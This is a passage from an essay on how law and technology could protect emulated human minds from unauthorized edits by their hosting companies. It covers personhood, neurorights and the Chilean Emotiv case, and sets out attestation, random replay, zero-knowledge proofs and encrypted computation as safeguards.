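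Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, recommends corporate legal personhood for advanced AI systems. He treats personhood as an adjustable bundle of rights and duties that implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. Each system would act through an operating company inside a holding company that humans control. This arrangement could let the accountant's operating company own her files and sue the host, but whoever controlled the holding company could approve the next edit. Brensing also considers it an advantage that the law could revoke this status. That makes sense for an untested machine, but it offers little security to someone who needs protection from powerful people.

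Chesterman accepts that any state could give AI systems legal personality, but thinks none should do so now. He worries that manufacturers would blame the artificial person for harm it caused, leaving victims to seek compensation from something that owned nothing. He also sees no evidence that any existing machine is conscious. If a faithful emulation would be conscious, the accountant has a good answer to the objection about consciousness. But Chesterman would wait for a machine that demonstrably experiences the world, and nobody agrees on what would demonstrate that, so the first emulations might remain property for years while courts waited for proof. He also lists the option of a law that reserves legal personality for natural persons and their institutions. A legislature worried about chatbots could pass such a law without considering that it would also exclude emulated people.

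American courts have rejected cases brought on behalf of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, whose lawyers argued that they were autonomous and self-aware. As Chesterman recounts, the courts reasoned that rights presuppose duties, which chimpanzees can't bear. Critics pointed out that babies can't bear them either. Even so, this reasoning would favour the accountant, because she could pay taxes and answer for her crimes.

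### What computer, copyright and contract law protect

If a hacker had made the same change, it would be a crime in many countries, and the law would treat the company as the victim. Computer-misuse laws generally prohibit doing things to a system that the people entitled to control it haven't authorised. Here those people made the edit themselves, so it was probably not an offence, even if the accountant objected.

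The law would also misclassify what the hacker had done. FRA's *Article 3*, a guide from the EU's agency for fundamental rights, quotes a directive listing the acts that EU countries must treat as terrorism when committed with a terrorist aim. The list includes attacks on a person's life or physical integrity and, in some cases, illegal interference with data. If terrorists rewrote the minds of ten thousand emulations, prosecutors would have to rely on the entry about data.

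Copyright protects authors and whoever acquires their rights. The company may own the simulator program or have a licence to change it. A brain model is more like a set of measurements than a written work, so copyright may not cover it. Even if it does, the accountant is not the model's author.

She might not own what she wrote either. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin note that the US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. A court in Shenzhen accepted that stories written by the AI system Dreamwriter could be copyrighted, but gave the rights to Tencent, which made it. Brensing reports that authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Switzerland similarly refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor, on the grounds that only a natural person can be one. If courts treated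 the accountant the same way, she would struggle to earn the money to move to a better host.

Marinotti and Lubin's main subject is *Upload*, a television comedy in which a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual afterlife. Horizen can edit, slow down or delete these "uploads", depending on their membership plan and whether anyone has paid. Nathan, the main character, accepts the terms of service while dying on a hospital trolley, and so gives up the power to make contracts, own property or go to court. His girlfriend holds the account, so she controls what he buys, wears and eats. Marinotti and Lubin point out that Nathan is the product Horizen sells to its customers, who are the living. If Horizen breaks its terms, he has no remedy. Even the show's human rights activists campaign for everyone to have the chance to be uploaded, and largely ignore the people who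 already have been.

The accountant's contract would probably work in much the same way. If the company had promised not to alter her, her daughter could sue it for breach, but a court might award the daughter little more than a refund. If the daughter had grown tired of her mother's complaints and asked the company to make her more placid, the company would not have broken the contract.

Marinotti and Lubin think terms like Horizen's would survive under current Californian law. A court there can void a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if its results are overly harsh or one-sided, even when one side had all the bargaining power. They expect that courts that don't see uploads as persons won't recognise that anyone has treated them harshly. This may be too pessimistic. Californian courts consider whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it, and Nathan was then a living man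 with all his legal rights. A judge could well find it harsh to make a dying man sign away everything his uploaded self might need. But someone with standing would still have to bring the case, and winning it wouldn't give Nathan any rights of his own.

Data protection law looks more promising, since it gives people some control over information about themselves. But Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino's *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* explains that Chilean and EU data law apply only to data about an identifiable natural person. The EU regulation also excludes the dead, so it would protect neither the woman who died nor the emulation. The paper suggests giving data that shows lasting features of a brain more protection than data about passing activity. For an emulation, this would protect the brain model better than the running state, although an operator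 could terrify the emulation by editing the running state alone.

The table shows who could complain if different people made the same edit.

| Who edits the accountant | Computer-misuse law | Copyright | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker | The company | Whoever owns any protected code the hacker changed | The daughter, if the company had promised good security |
| The company | Probably nobody | The program's owner, if the company's licence forbids changes | The daughter, if the terms forbid edits |
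| The company, at the daughter's request | Probably nobody | The program's owner, if the company's licence forbids changes | Nobody |
| The accountant herself | The company, though it couldn't have her prosecuted | The program's owner, if she changed the program | The company, against the daughter |

The accountant could not complain in any of these cases. She is worst off in the last one, where she has changed only her own mind and her daughter may bear the consequences.

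### What mental-integrity law would add

If a court accepted the accountant as a natural person, she could sue in her own name. She could also rely on laws that protect the mind, provided their wording covers someone without a living brain.

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights fits an emulation quite well. It gives "everyone" the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity" and doesn't mention brains. But the official explanations reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights call this a right to "human integrity", and Eurac Research's *The 3rd of all EU-r rights* interprets the article as protecting all human beings. A court would first have to rule that the article covers emulations before one could rely on it. The article also requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology, but a company that edited an emulation to cut its support costs could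 plausibly argue that this requirement didn't apply because it was practising neither.

More seriously, the Charter wouldn't bind the company directly. The European Commission's *Know your rights* explains that even the authorities of EU countries have to comply with the Charter only when implementing EU law. The accountant would need a more specific law that required private firms to respect the right. The EU already has one for drug trials, which researchers may conduct only if they safeguard their subjects' rights to physical and mental integrity. A law on hosting emulations could include the same condition.

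National constitutions vary more than one might expect from the Charter. Germany's, which is in FRA's collection, protects "physical integrity" and mentions mental mistreatment only for people in custody. A German emulation might have to rely instead on the right to the free development of one's personality.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance, intended partly to ensure that people keep control over "their mind and body". According to a guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. A brain emulation has no such nervous system, so the recommendation may not cover edits to its source code.

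However, the recommendation's rules on data come close to her case. Feinholz's *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2026) says the draft defined neural data as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. A brain model records structure, so it seems to qualify. The guide adds that states should protect such data, for example by requiring explicit consent or a legal basis before anyone collects, shares or modifies them, except in life-threatening emergencies. Modifying the accountant's data would alter her mind, not just falsify a record as it would with data from a headset. The drafters probably weren't thinking of emulations, and the person entitled to give consent would presumably be the woman who died. Even so, a country that wrote this rule into law could extend it to emulations by changing a few words. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts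 First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that binding laws could follow, since UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

Other definitions would need more revision. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák quote one that includes devices which "emulate" neural systems, but only the neural systems of natural persons. Under that definition, the emulated accountant would count as a device.

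### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

Chile has gone further than most countries by putting brain activity into its constitution. The amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, 2021), requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to protect "la actividad cerebral" (brain activity) in particular, along with the information that comes from it. The accountant would have to persuade a court that simulated brain activity counts. Any recordings that researchers made while she was alive clearly come from brain activity, but her wiring diagram comes from dead tissue, so a literal reading of the amendment might leave out much of what makes her the person she is.

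A case under the amendment soon reached Chile's Supreme Court. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had co-sponsored the amendment, bought an Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. Because he used the free licence, his recordings stayed in Emotiv's cloud and he couldn't export them. He complained that the device didn't adequately protect its users' brain information (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). Emotiv replied that he had read detailed terms and expressly agreed to them, but the court found that the company had infringed his rights to mental integrity and privacy. According to a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN, 2025), the Chilean court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about his use of the headset.

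This ruling would help the accountant in some ways, because the defendant was a private company and the terms Girardi had accepted didn't protect it. But Emotiv had only recorded his brain activity, so the ruling offers little guidance on altering a mind. The same remedy would also kill the accountant, because the hosting company would have to delete everything it had stored about her.

Chile hasn't yet enacted the detailed law that the amendment calls for. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that a bill had passed the Senate and that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing experts on it in April 2026. Chile's public health agency decided in 2024 that Insight wasn't a medical device and so fell outside its ordinary powers. An emulation host, which treats no patients, might fall outside those powers too.

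Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, think the whole approach is mistaken. The reform began as a plan for five "neurorights", based on proposals by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, including rights to mental privacy, personal identity and free will. Legislators found it hard to define terms such as "mind" and settled for the shorter text. The critics consider that text redundant because Chile's constitution already protected mental integrity and privacy. In their view, a new way of violating a right doesn't create a new right, just as new weapons don't change the right to life. They also think the Supreme Court should have decided Girardi's case under data protection law, and that it never made clear how the company had interfered with his rights.

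Belisario and colleagues also object that rights belong to a whole person, so a law that protects the brain protects the wrong thing. This objection matters more for emulations, and in the accountant's case it is clearly right. A law about brains might not cover her, while an ordinary right to mental integrity would as soon as she counted as a person. Ienca and Andorno's proposed rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity would also suit her better than Chile's wording, because they name the mind rather than the brain. The charge of redundancy is less convincing in her case, since the existing rights belong to persons and she doesn't yet count as one.

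| Text | What it protects | Who or what it depends on | Could the accountant use it against the company, if she were a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Physical and mental integrity | "Everyone", probably meaning human beings | Not directly |
| UNESCO recommendation | Freedom of thought and neural data | A human nervous system, or data about one | No, because it isn't binding |
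| Chile's constitution | Mental integrity and brain activity | Persons, brains and data from brain activity | Probably, as Girardi did |
| Ienca and Andorno's proposals | Mental integrity and psychological continuity | A person's mind | No, because they aren't law |

### The smallest changes that would cover the edit

The shortest reform would be a one-sentence law declaring that emulations of human beings are natural persons, but it would also be one of the most far-reaching. It would immediately raise questions about voting, inheritance and marriage. If someone started a thousand copies of the accountant, for example, each copy might be entitled to vote. A legislature that only wanted to stop edits like the company's could do so with a narrower law and leave those questions for later.

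A legislature could begin by making it a crime to significantly alter an emulation's mind without its consent, by a process that doesn't respond to its reasons. Owning the computer would be no defence. Because the state would prosecute, the emulation wouldn't need to be a legal person, just as a dog doesn't need to be one to be protected by cruelty laws. Chesterman suggests that similar laws could protect social robots, mainly for the sake of human feelings, but an emulation would deserve protection for its own sake.

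The offence would need exceptions for emergency repairs and for edits that a court orders under rules like those for forced medication. Without them, the law could block necessary treatment, as Chile's bill might. According to Belisario and colleagues, the bill would forbid using neurotechnology on patients who can't consent, which could rule out deep brain stimulation for some people and urgent treatment after a stroke. An equally strict law on emulations would forbid repairing one that woke in agony and couldn't consent.

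Someone would also need standing to sue, so that the accountant could get an injunction or compensation even if prosecutors didn't bring a case. New Zealand has given legal personality to the Whanganui River, which acts through human guardians. Alexander and colleagues point out that the legal person in such cases is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river. The accountant could have a guardian too, but she can disagree with her guardian, which a river can't do. The law should therefore let her choose and dismiss her guardian, and should not let the guardian consent to edits for her.

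Contract law would need a rule that no one else can agree to an edit on an emulation's behalf. The rule would cancel any term that gave the company or the account holder this power, including terms the person signed before the scan. The accountant's daughter could still choose a cheaper plan, but she couldn't have her mother edited to be more placid.

Courts would need a better remedy than the deletion order in the Emotiv case. The company should have to keep the accountant's last unedited state and offer to restore it. She would have to agree to the restoration, and she might be too placid to see a reason to. A court could first let the unedited state review the change for a limited time, as in Bostrom and Shulman's proposal.

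All of this would leave the accountant as somebody's property. If altering her became a crime but deleting her did not, a company tired of her complaints would find it safer to delete her. The same statute should therefore forbid the company to delete her and require it to hand over her files to another host if it no longer wants to run her.

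## Technical means of preventing and detecting edits

The accountant's daughter found out about the edit only because an engineer admitted it. An operator that kept quiet could break a law against editing and run little risk of being caught, so emulations would also need technology that blocks edits or reveals them.

Sandberg suggested two possible safeguards in 2014, writing that "encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant special purpose hardware might help" (quoted in Chomanski). An encrypted simulation would compute on scrambled data, so the operator could run a mind without being able to read it. Tamper-resistant hardware would run the emulation on a chip that even its owner couldn't easily open or alter.

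Whoever installs and enforces these protections would also have power over emulations, so an emulation would always have to trust someone. But technology can change whom it has to trust, and the accountant may be safer relying on a distant chip maker than on the company that is tired of her complaints.

### Hashes, attestation and enclaves

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a friend of the accountant keeps the hash of her simulator program, the friend can later use it to check whether the program has been changed.

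Developers can also sign a program's hash with a secret key, and a computer's owner can set the computer to run only signed programs. This keeps intruders from installing an altered simulator. It doesn't restrain an operator that holds the key, so it would be safer to require two signatures, one from the developer and one from the emulation.

An operator could still show the friend one program and run another. *Attestation* is meant to prevent this. The chip's maker builds a secret key into it. When a program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash and uses the key to sign a report containing it. The friend then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

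AI companies already work this way, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review from August 2026. Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after the server's attestation matches Google's own records. In 2025 Anthropic published a sketch of a system that checks every stage of a computer's start-up and releases decryption keys only if every stage passes. The same method could protect the accountant's brain model. Her files would stay encrypted on disk, and an operator that swapped in a different simulator wouldn't receive the key.

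A *secure enclave* is a part of the processor that protects a running program by isolating it from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's tools. An operator couldn't use a debugging tool to reset a neuron's voltage, for example, because the tool couldn't reach the enclave's memory. Someone would still have to check the approved simulator's code for maintenance commands that could make the same change, since attestation confirms only which program is running.

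*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three weaknesses of enclaves: they depend on proprietary hardware, have limited memory, and are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect clues such as timing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe enclaves as fast but say users must trust both the chip vendor and the way it built the enclave. noze adds that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service from the threats covered by the secure mode of its H100, a widely used AI chip.

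Those exclusions matter more for an emulation than for most customers, because the operator may keep the chip in its own building for decades and can switch off the power at any time. Memory would also be a problem. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections took up one byte, the brain model would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The chips would all have to attest to one another, and someone would have to protect the links between them.

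### Checking a mind that changes

A fixed hash works well for the simulator program, which should change only when somebody installs an update. It also works for the accountant's first brain model, because her friend can use it to confirm that the operator started the right person. But by the next morning she has formed new memories, so her brain model has a new hash. The friend would see a mismatch whether or not the operator had deleted an old memory.

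A checker therefore has to test every change, by asking whether each step of the simulation followed the rule:

*new state = F(old state, input)*

The state includes both the brain model and its running state. The input is whatever reaches the emulation's senses, and *F* is the approved simulator program, including its plasticity rule. If piano practice strengthened one of the accountant's synapses, applying *F* to the old state and the feel of the keys will reproduce the new strength. If an operator entered the new strength directly, *F* will probably produce a different value.

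The record also has to include any random numbers the simulator used, because otherwise an operator could pass off an edit as noise. Edits the accountant agreed to would also break the rule, so each one needs a signed permission in the record.

The operator would publish a hash of the whole mind after every step, so that any later change to the record could be detected. It could compute this hash with a *Merkle tree*. The computer divides the mind into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Anyone who has this last hash can check a single block with one extra hash for each level of the tree. A mind of 100 terabytes in blocks of 1,000 bytes would have 100 billion blocks, and checking any one of them would take 37 extra hashes.

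### Replaying a random sample

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a similar scheme for language models. The host commits its intermediate results to Merkle trees, and a random procedure then picks positions the host couldn't have predicted. Anyone can recalculate the results at those positions and compare them with the committed ones, so a single honest checker is enough to expose cheating.

Suppose a checker replays a fraction *p* of an emulation's steps, chosen independently at random, and the operator has altered *k* of them. The chance of missing any one altered step is 1 − *p*, and the chance of missing them all is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

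*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If the checker replays 1 per cent of the steps and the operator altered 300, the chance of catching at least one altered step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the operator instead makes a large edit in a single step, the chance of catching it is only 1 per cent.

| Steps altered | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
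| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random replay is good at catching interference that has to continue. If the simulator takes 1,000 steps a second, an operator who silences a neuron by resetting its voltage at every step would alter 300 steps in under a third of a second. Weakening the neuron's synapses instead requires only one edit. Every later step follows correctly from the altered state, so replaying those steps does not reveal the edit.

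The edits that matter most, such as deleting a memory or planting a loyalty, could each be made in a single step. A checker could improve its odds of catching them by sampling neurons as well as steps. With a Merkle tree, it could pick 1 per cent of the neurons at every step and recalculate only those, using their old values and the signals they received. An edit to 300 neurons in one step would then count as 300 alterations, and the checker would catch it 95 per cent of the time for about the same amount of simulation. Fetching and hashing all those values would add a lot of work. An edit to two or three neurons would usually get through, but memories and loyalties probably involve many more.

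The checker must choose its sample after the operator has published the hash, or the operator could behave well only on the steps it knew the checker would replay. The checker should also announce its choice immediately so that the operator can discard each old state almost at once, because keeping a full copy of a 100-terabyte mind for every step would use 100,000 terabytes of storage a second.

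Replay also requires two computers running the same unedited emulation to get exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If a neuron fires above 15 mV, one machine might calculate 15.0001 and the other 14.9999. The neuron would then fire in only one simulation, and the two would drift apart. A checker that allowed for such differences could let an operator hide small edits.

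Work on language models suggests that engineers can solve this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on rented NVIDIA chips and got results identical to the last bit by keeping the same chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests handled together. Results differed only when a few routines added up partial results in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly predicted the results of several types of NVIDIA chip. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, and reports identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Modellers could build an emulation's simulator either way if they planned for it from the start.

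### Full replay and parallel hosts

Replaying every step would catch any edit that broke the rule, however small, but it would roughly double the computation required. An operator might accept that for an annual audit or after a complaint.

A more serious worry is that a full replay might create a second experience. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If they are right, replaying an hour in which the accountant was in agony would create another hour of agony. She would never remember it, because the replay changes nothing in her own files, but patients who forget a painful operation still suffer during it. Someone who thinks an exact repetition adds no experience would see no harm in the replay, and there is no agreed way to settle the question.

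Replaying an emulation's computation to check for edits may repeat her experiences, but checking small, scattered samples largely avoids this. Replaying 1 per cent of a year in one stretch would cover about three and a half days of her life, which is long enough to include experiences. The same amount scattered over isolated thousandths of a second may not include any, and recalculating a single neuron surely doesn't. Scattered samples are also better at catching edits, because 300 consecutive altered steps could easily fall between two long stretches of replay.

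Several independent companies could instead run the accountant at the same time from the same inputs and compare hashes as they go. Xia and colleagues point out that this kind of arrangement needs only one honest host, provided a referee can settle disputes. To avoid replaying everything, the referee compares the hosts' records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they began to differ, and so on. A day at 1,000 steps a second contains 86.4 million steps, so 27 comparisons would find the first disagreement. The referee then recalculates that one step to see which host is wrong.

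With parallel hosts, if one company edited the accountant, an unedited version of her would also still be running at another, with no memories missing. However, three hosts could mean three times as much experience, and three companies would hold files that they could copy or read. An attacker who wanted to rehearse a conversation on a stolen copy would have three places to steal one from. The hosts would also have to use different suppliers, because a flaw in shared software would affect every version of her equally and leave their hashes matching.

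### Proofs of correct computation

A host can also prove mathematically that it followed the rule. It turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, without trusting a chip maker. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the checker doesn't learn the private values, so the accountant's friend could confirm, without seeing any of her thoughts, that nobody had edited her.

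Producing the proof takes the most computation. Measurements in *zkComposer* (2026) show that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of a small language model's work, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine needed to do that work without a proof. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) estimates that general-purpose proofs take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program.

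The closest existing method to proving that a mind changed only by learning is proving a step of fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a language model using new data. Xia and colleagues report that this takes two to four minutes per step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one day of the accountant's life would take her own computers nearly three years, and longer still because a brain is much larger than these models. Proving a random 1 per cent of the steps would reduce the three years to ten days, but would again probably miss an edit made in a single step.

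*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, says that this overhead still rules out proofs for the largest models and needs more research. But the overhead is falling quickly. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced a system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. An academic system that Xia and colleagues list produced 86 tokens a minute on ordinary processors, with a model less than a hundredth of the size. noze notes that Attestable's announcement didn't give the time each proof took, so nobody can calculate the slowdown from it. Even so, it would be rash to assume that the overhead will still be 1,000-fold when someone first emulates a human.

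Proofs may not avoid the problem of repeated experience. Xia and colleagues explain that the host must recalculate every intermediate value in a different kind of arithmetic before it can prove anything. If a second run of the accountant's mind is a second experience, this recalculation might be one too.

### What a correct record can miss

A record can follow the rule at every step and still leave out part of what happened. For example, an operator could restore the accountant's saved state from last month, delete everything recorded since, and continue from there. To prevent this, someone outside the company could keep the latest hash, or a tamper-resistant chip could number the steps and sign each number only once.

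A forged news report is harder to detect. Checking against the rule takes the input as given, so it only confirms that the accountant reacted to the forgery as she naturally would. Newspapers and friends could digitally sign what they send her, but nobody can sign the view from a virtual window.

| What the operator does | Working enclave | 1% replay of whole steps | Full replay or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
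| Deletes a memory in one step | Prevented | Caught 1% of the time | Caught |
| Raises her mood at every step for a second | Prevented | Almost always caught | Caught |
| Goes back to last month's saved state | Prevented if a chip numbers the steps | Caught if an outsider has the latest hash | Caught if an outsider has the latest hash |
| Shows her a forged news report | Not prevented | Not caught | Not caught |

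### Encrypted simulation

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. For example, suppose someone wants to add 3 and 5 on a computer they don't trust. They multiply both numbers by a secret key, 7, and send 21 and 35. The computer adds them and returns 56. They divide by 7 to get 8, the correct sum, without the computer ever having access to the 3, the 5 or the 8. Real schemes are far harder to break and can also multiply, which is enough to approximate most other calculations.

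Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. In the toy example, the computer could double its answer to 112 before returning it. The owner would divide by 7, get 16, and have no way to tell that anything was wrong. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) state in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* that homomorphic encryption alone "does not guarantee the integrity of the computation". An operator that knew which encrypted blocks held the synapses of the accountant's amygdala could halve all their strengths without learning the original values. It could also delete her or restore an old encrypted state.

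Encryption would still make precise edits much harder. An operator that tried to record which neurons fired while the accountant read a job advertisement would see only scrambled numbers. It also couldn't easily test edits on copies, because their answers would be encrypted too. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that hiding data from a host can also make tampering detectable with only a few extra tokens. For an emulation, test calculations with known answers could be hidden among the real ones. A host that altered data blindly would spoil some of the tests, though it might miss them if it changed only one small region.

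Somebody or something would also have to hold the key and decrypt the accountant's words so that people outside could talk to her. If the operator holds the key, the encryption protects her only from outsiders. A friend could hold it, but would then have to take part in every conversation. A small tamper-resistant chip could decrypt her words automatically, and it would be easier to protect than the thousand or more chips needed to run her whole brain.

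The main practical obstacle is speed. An IEEE Spectrum report from March 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, says that encrypted computing can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer on today's chips. At 10,000 times, an hour-long meeting would take the accountant more than a year. She wouldn't feel the delay, but she couldn't work with her colleagues in real time.

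Computing on encrypted data is also getting faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an encrypted 128-token text through a language model in 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for an input of the same size on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Specialized chips may help more. Intel's Heracles does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* in Tom's Hardware. The chip designs in *WHET* (2026) would run encrypted image-recognition networks in 33 to 239 milliseconds, compared with several minutes or more on a single processor thread.

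These timings cover only the encryption. Fan and colleagues assume a server that may try to read the data but follows its instructions. An emulation would also need protection from malicious servers, which might not follow them, so it would have to combine encryption with proofs, which would add computing time. Cascudo and colleagues can prove encrypted calculations for small neural networks, with 48 to 192 multiplications of encrypted data, in minutes. That is a large improvement on earlier work, but a single step of a human brain emulation would involve trillions of multiplications.

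An encrypted emulation might not be conscious, either. Sandberg's definition requires essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain, and in an encrypted simulation none of the stored numbers looks like a voltage. A functionalist could reply that each scrambled number still plays the role of the voltage it encodes, since decrypting it at any moment would give the right value. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical interactions like the brain's would be even less inclined to consider an encrypted emulation conscious than an ordinary one.

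### Why an emulation can't check itself

Suppose the accountant has her operator pause her every night. Her brain model shouldn't change while she is paused, so she writes down its hash each evening and compares it with the new hash each morning.

An operator that edited an emulation overnight could also change the note where she had written down the hash of her code. If she had memorised the hash instead, the operator could edit the memory. It could also make her screen display the old hash, or leave the numbers alone and make her feel sure that they matched. She might then clearly remember years of careful checks that she never made.

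If the accountant asked a friend to keep the hash, the friend could discover the edit but couldn't reliably warn her. Any warning would reach her through senses that the operator controls, and the operator might have edited her to distrust the friend. Signing the warning wouldn't solve this, because she would have to verify the signature with the operator's computer or her own altered mind.

Someone outside the emulation, whose mind and equipment the operator can't alter, therefore has to do the checking. That person should receive hashes and attestation reports automatically, even if the accountant hasn't complained, and should treat a missing report as a warning. If the record shows an unauthorised edit, the case shouldn't be closed just because she insists she feels fine, since the edit may be making her say so.

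Her signature on software updates has the same weakness, because an operator could edit her to sign anything. Before accepting the signature, the outside checker should confirm that her record is unbroken up to the moment she signed.

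## Institutions, inspection and remedies

An outside inspector who finds an unauthorised edit can prove that someone altered the emulation, but can't make the operator undo the edit. That requires someone with power over the operator, and Chomanski warns that such people could abuse their power too.

### Owning the hardware

Sandberg proposed in 2014 that emulated people should have strict privacy and own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection over it. If the accountant owned the computer she ran on, a company that opened her files without permission would be interfering with her property, and she wouldn't have to prove what the edit had done to her mind.

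She would first need the legal capacity to own property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, though it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take power. Without that capacity, she would have to rely on a company like the one Brensing describes to hold the hardware for her.

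Cost is another obstacle. The accountant's brain model might fill over a thousand of today's AI chips, so she would probably have to rent them. Even if she bought them, they would sit in someone else's building, where a technician with the right password could still edit her.

Chomanski himself objects that ordinary people would have to enforce the accountant's property rights, while the proposal assumes that ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations. But imperfect police and judges protect houses fairly well, partly because a burglar can't usually count on both to ignore the crime. Ownership would help the accountant in the same way, by making the operator answer to people outside the company.

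Some emulations, such as one that woke up confused after a bad scan, couldn't manage property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contrasts human ownership of an AI system with human guardianship. An owner can usually transfer, modify or destroy what they own, while a guardian has a fiduciary duty to act in the ward's interests. An operator that owned an emulation would therefore have the power over its code that the right is supposed to deny to operators. A guardian would be much better for the confused emulation, but should lose the role once the emulation can decide for itself.

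### Licences, child protection and ethics boards

A government could instead license operators, monitor them and punish those who edit people unlawfully. Chomanski looks at how similar systems have worked for others who can't easily protect themselves.

Licensing resembles the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's proposal that parents should need a licence. Christopher Freiman objects that even if good standards for parents exist, politics would often decide which standards the government used. Chomanski expects the same with emulations, especially if a licence brings money or prestige. The largest hosting company might lobby for a test that only it could pass, even if the test had nothing to do with how emulations lived.

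He looks to child protection for evidence on monitoring and punishment. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there are anecdotes of officials abusing their position. He adds that parents tend to have a special bond with their children, which an emulation's makers probably wouldn't have with it.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because edits should be easier to prove than neglect. A social worker often has to guess what happened in a family's home, whereas an inspector could compare the accountant's files with a signed record of every permitted change. However, the record wouldn't show how much an edit had hurt her.

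The philosopher John Basl points out that research on artificial consciousness lacks the oversight that protects research subjects. Ethics boards could provide it, but Chomanski finds little solid evidence that they protect people. One critic thinks they have done badly, and other researchers say nobody has workable criteria for judging them. Because these boards review research, a company that edited the emulated accountant to cut support costs might never have to consult one.

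Chomanski doesn't think operators should be free to do as they like, because corrupt ones could dominate the emulated people they run. He also thinks an outright ban on making emulations would give up the benefits of emulation and might create a black market.

### Buying protection and moving away

He prefers to rely on competition. An emulation that earned money could pay a protection agency to guard it, and switch to another if the first did a bad job. Agencies would look for badly treated emulations because each one would be a potential customer, and they might monitor energy use to find secret laboratories. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete to protect them in return for taxes. The scheme is attractive because it gives selfish people a reason to protect emulations.

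Paying an agency for protection works best for an emulation with a good income. But if wages fall to the cost of running a worker, as Shulman expects, an emulated accountant might earn $100 a day and spend all of it on computing. If an agency charges $2 a day, she can't pay, and running for fewer hours wouldn't help, because her earnings would fall along with her costs. If every emulation refused to work unprotected, wages would have to rise by $2, but anyone willing to go without protection could undercut the rest. A law could stop this by making every employer pay for protection, but emulations would then depend on the government, which Chomanski hoped to avoid.

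A host controls an emulation's connection to the outside, so it can stop her from transferring her files elsewhere and block her messages to an agency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests requiring that sentient digital minds have some way to express a desire to leave. That would help an emulation only if her message reached somebody who could make the host let her go.

Moving software means copying it, so even after a successful move, the old host could keep its files and run them again. One copy of the accountant would have escaped, but another would still be on the old host, remembering her plan to leave. A right to exit would therefore have to include deletion of the files left behind, and someone would have to check that they were deleted.

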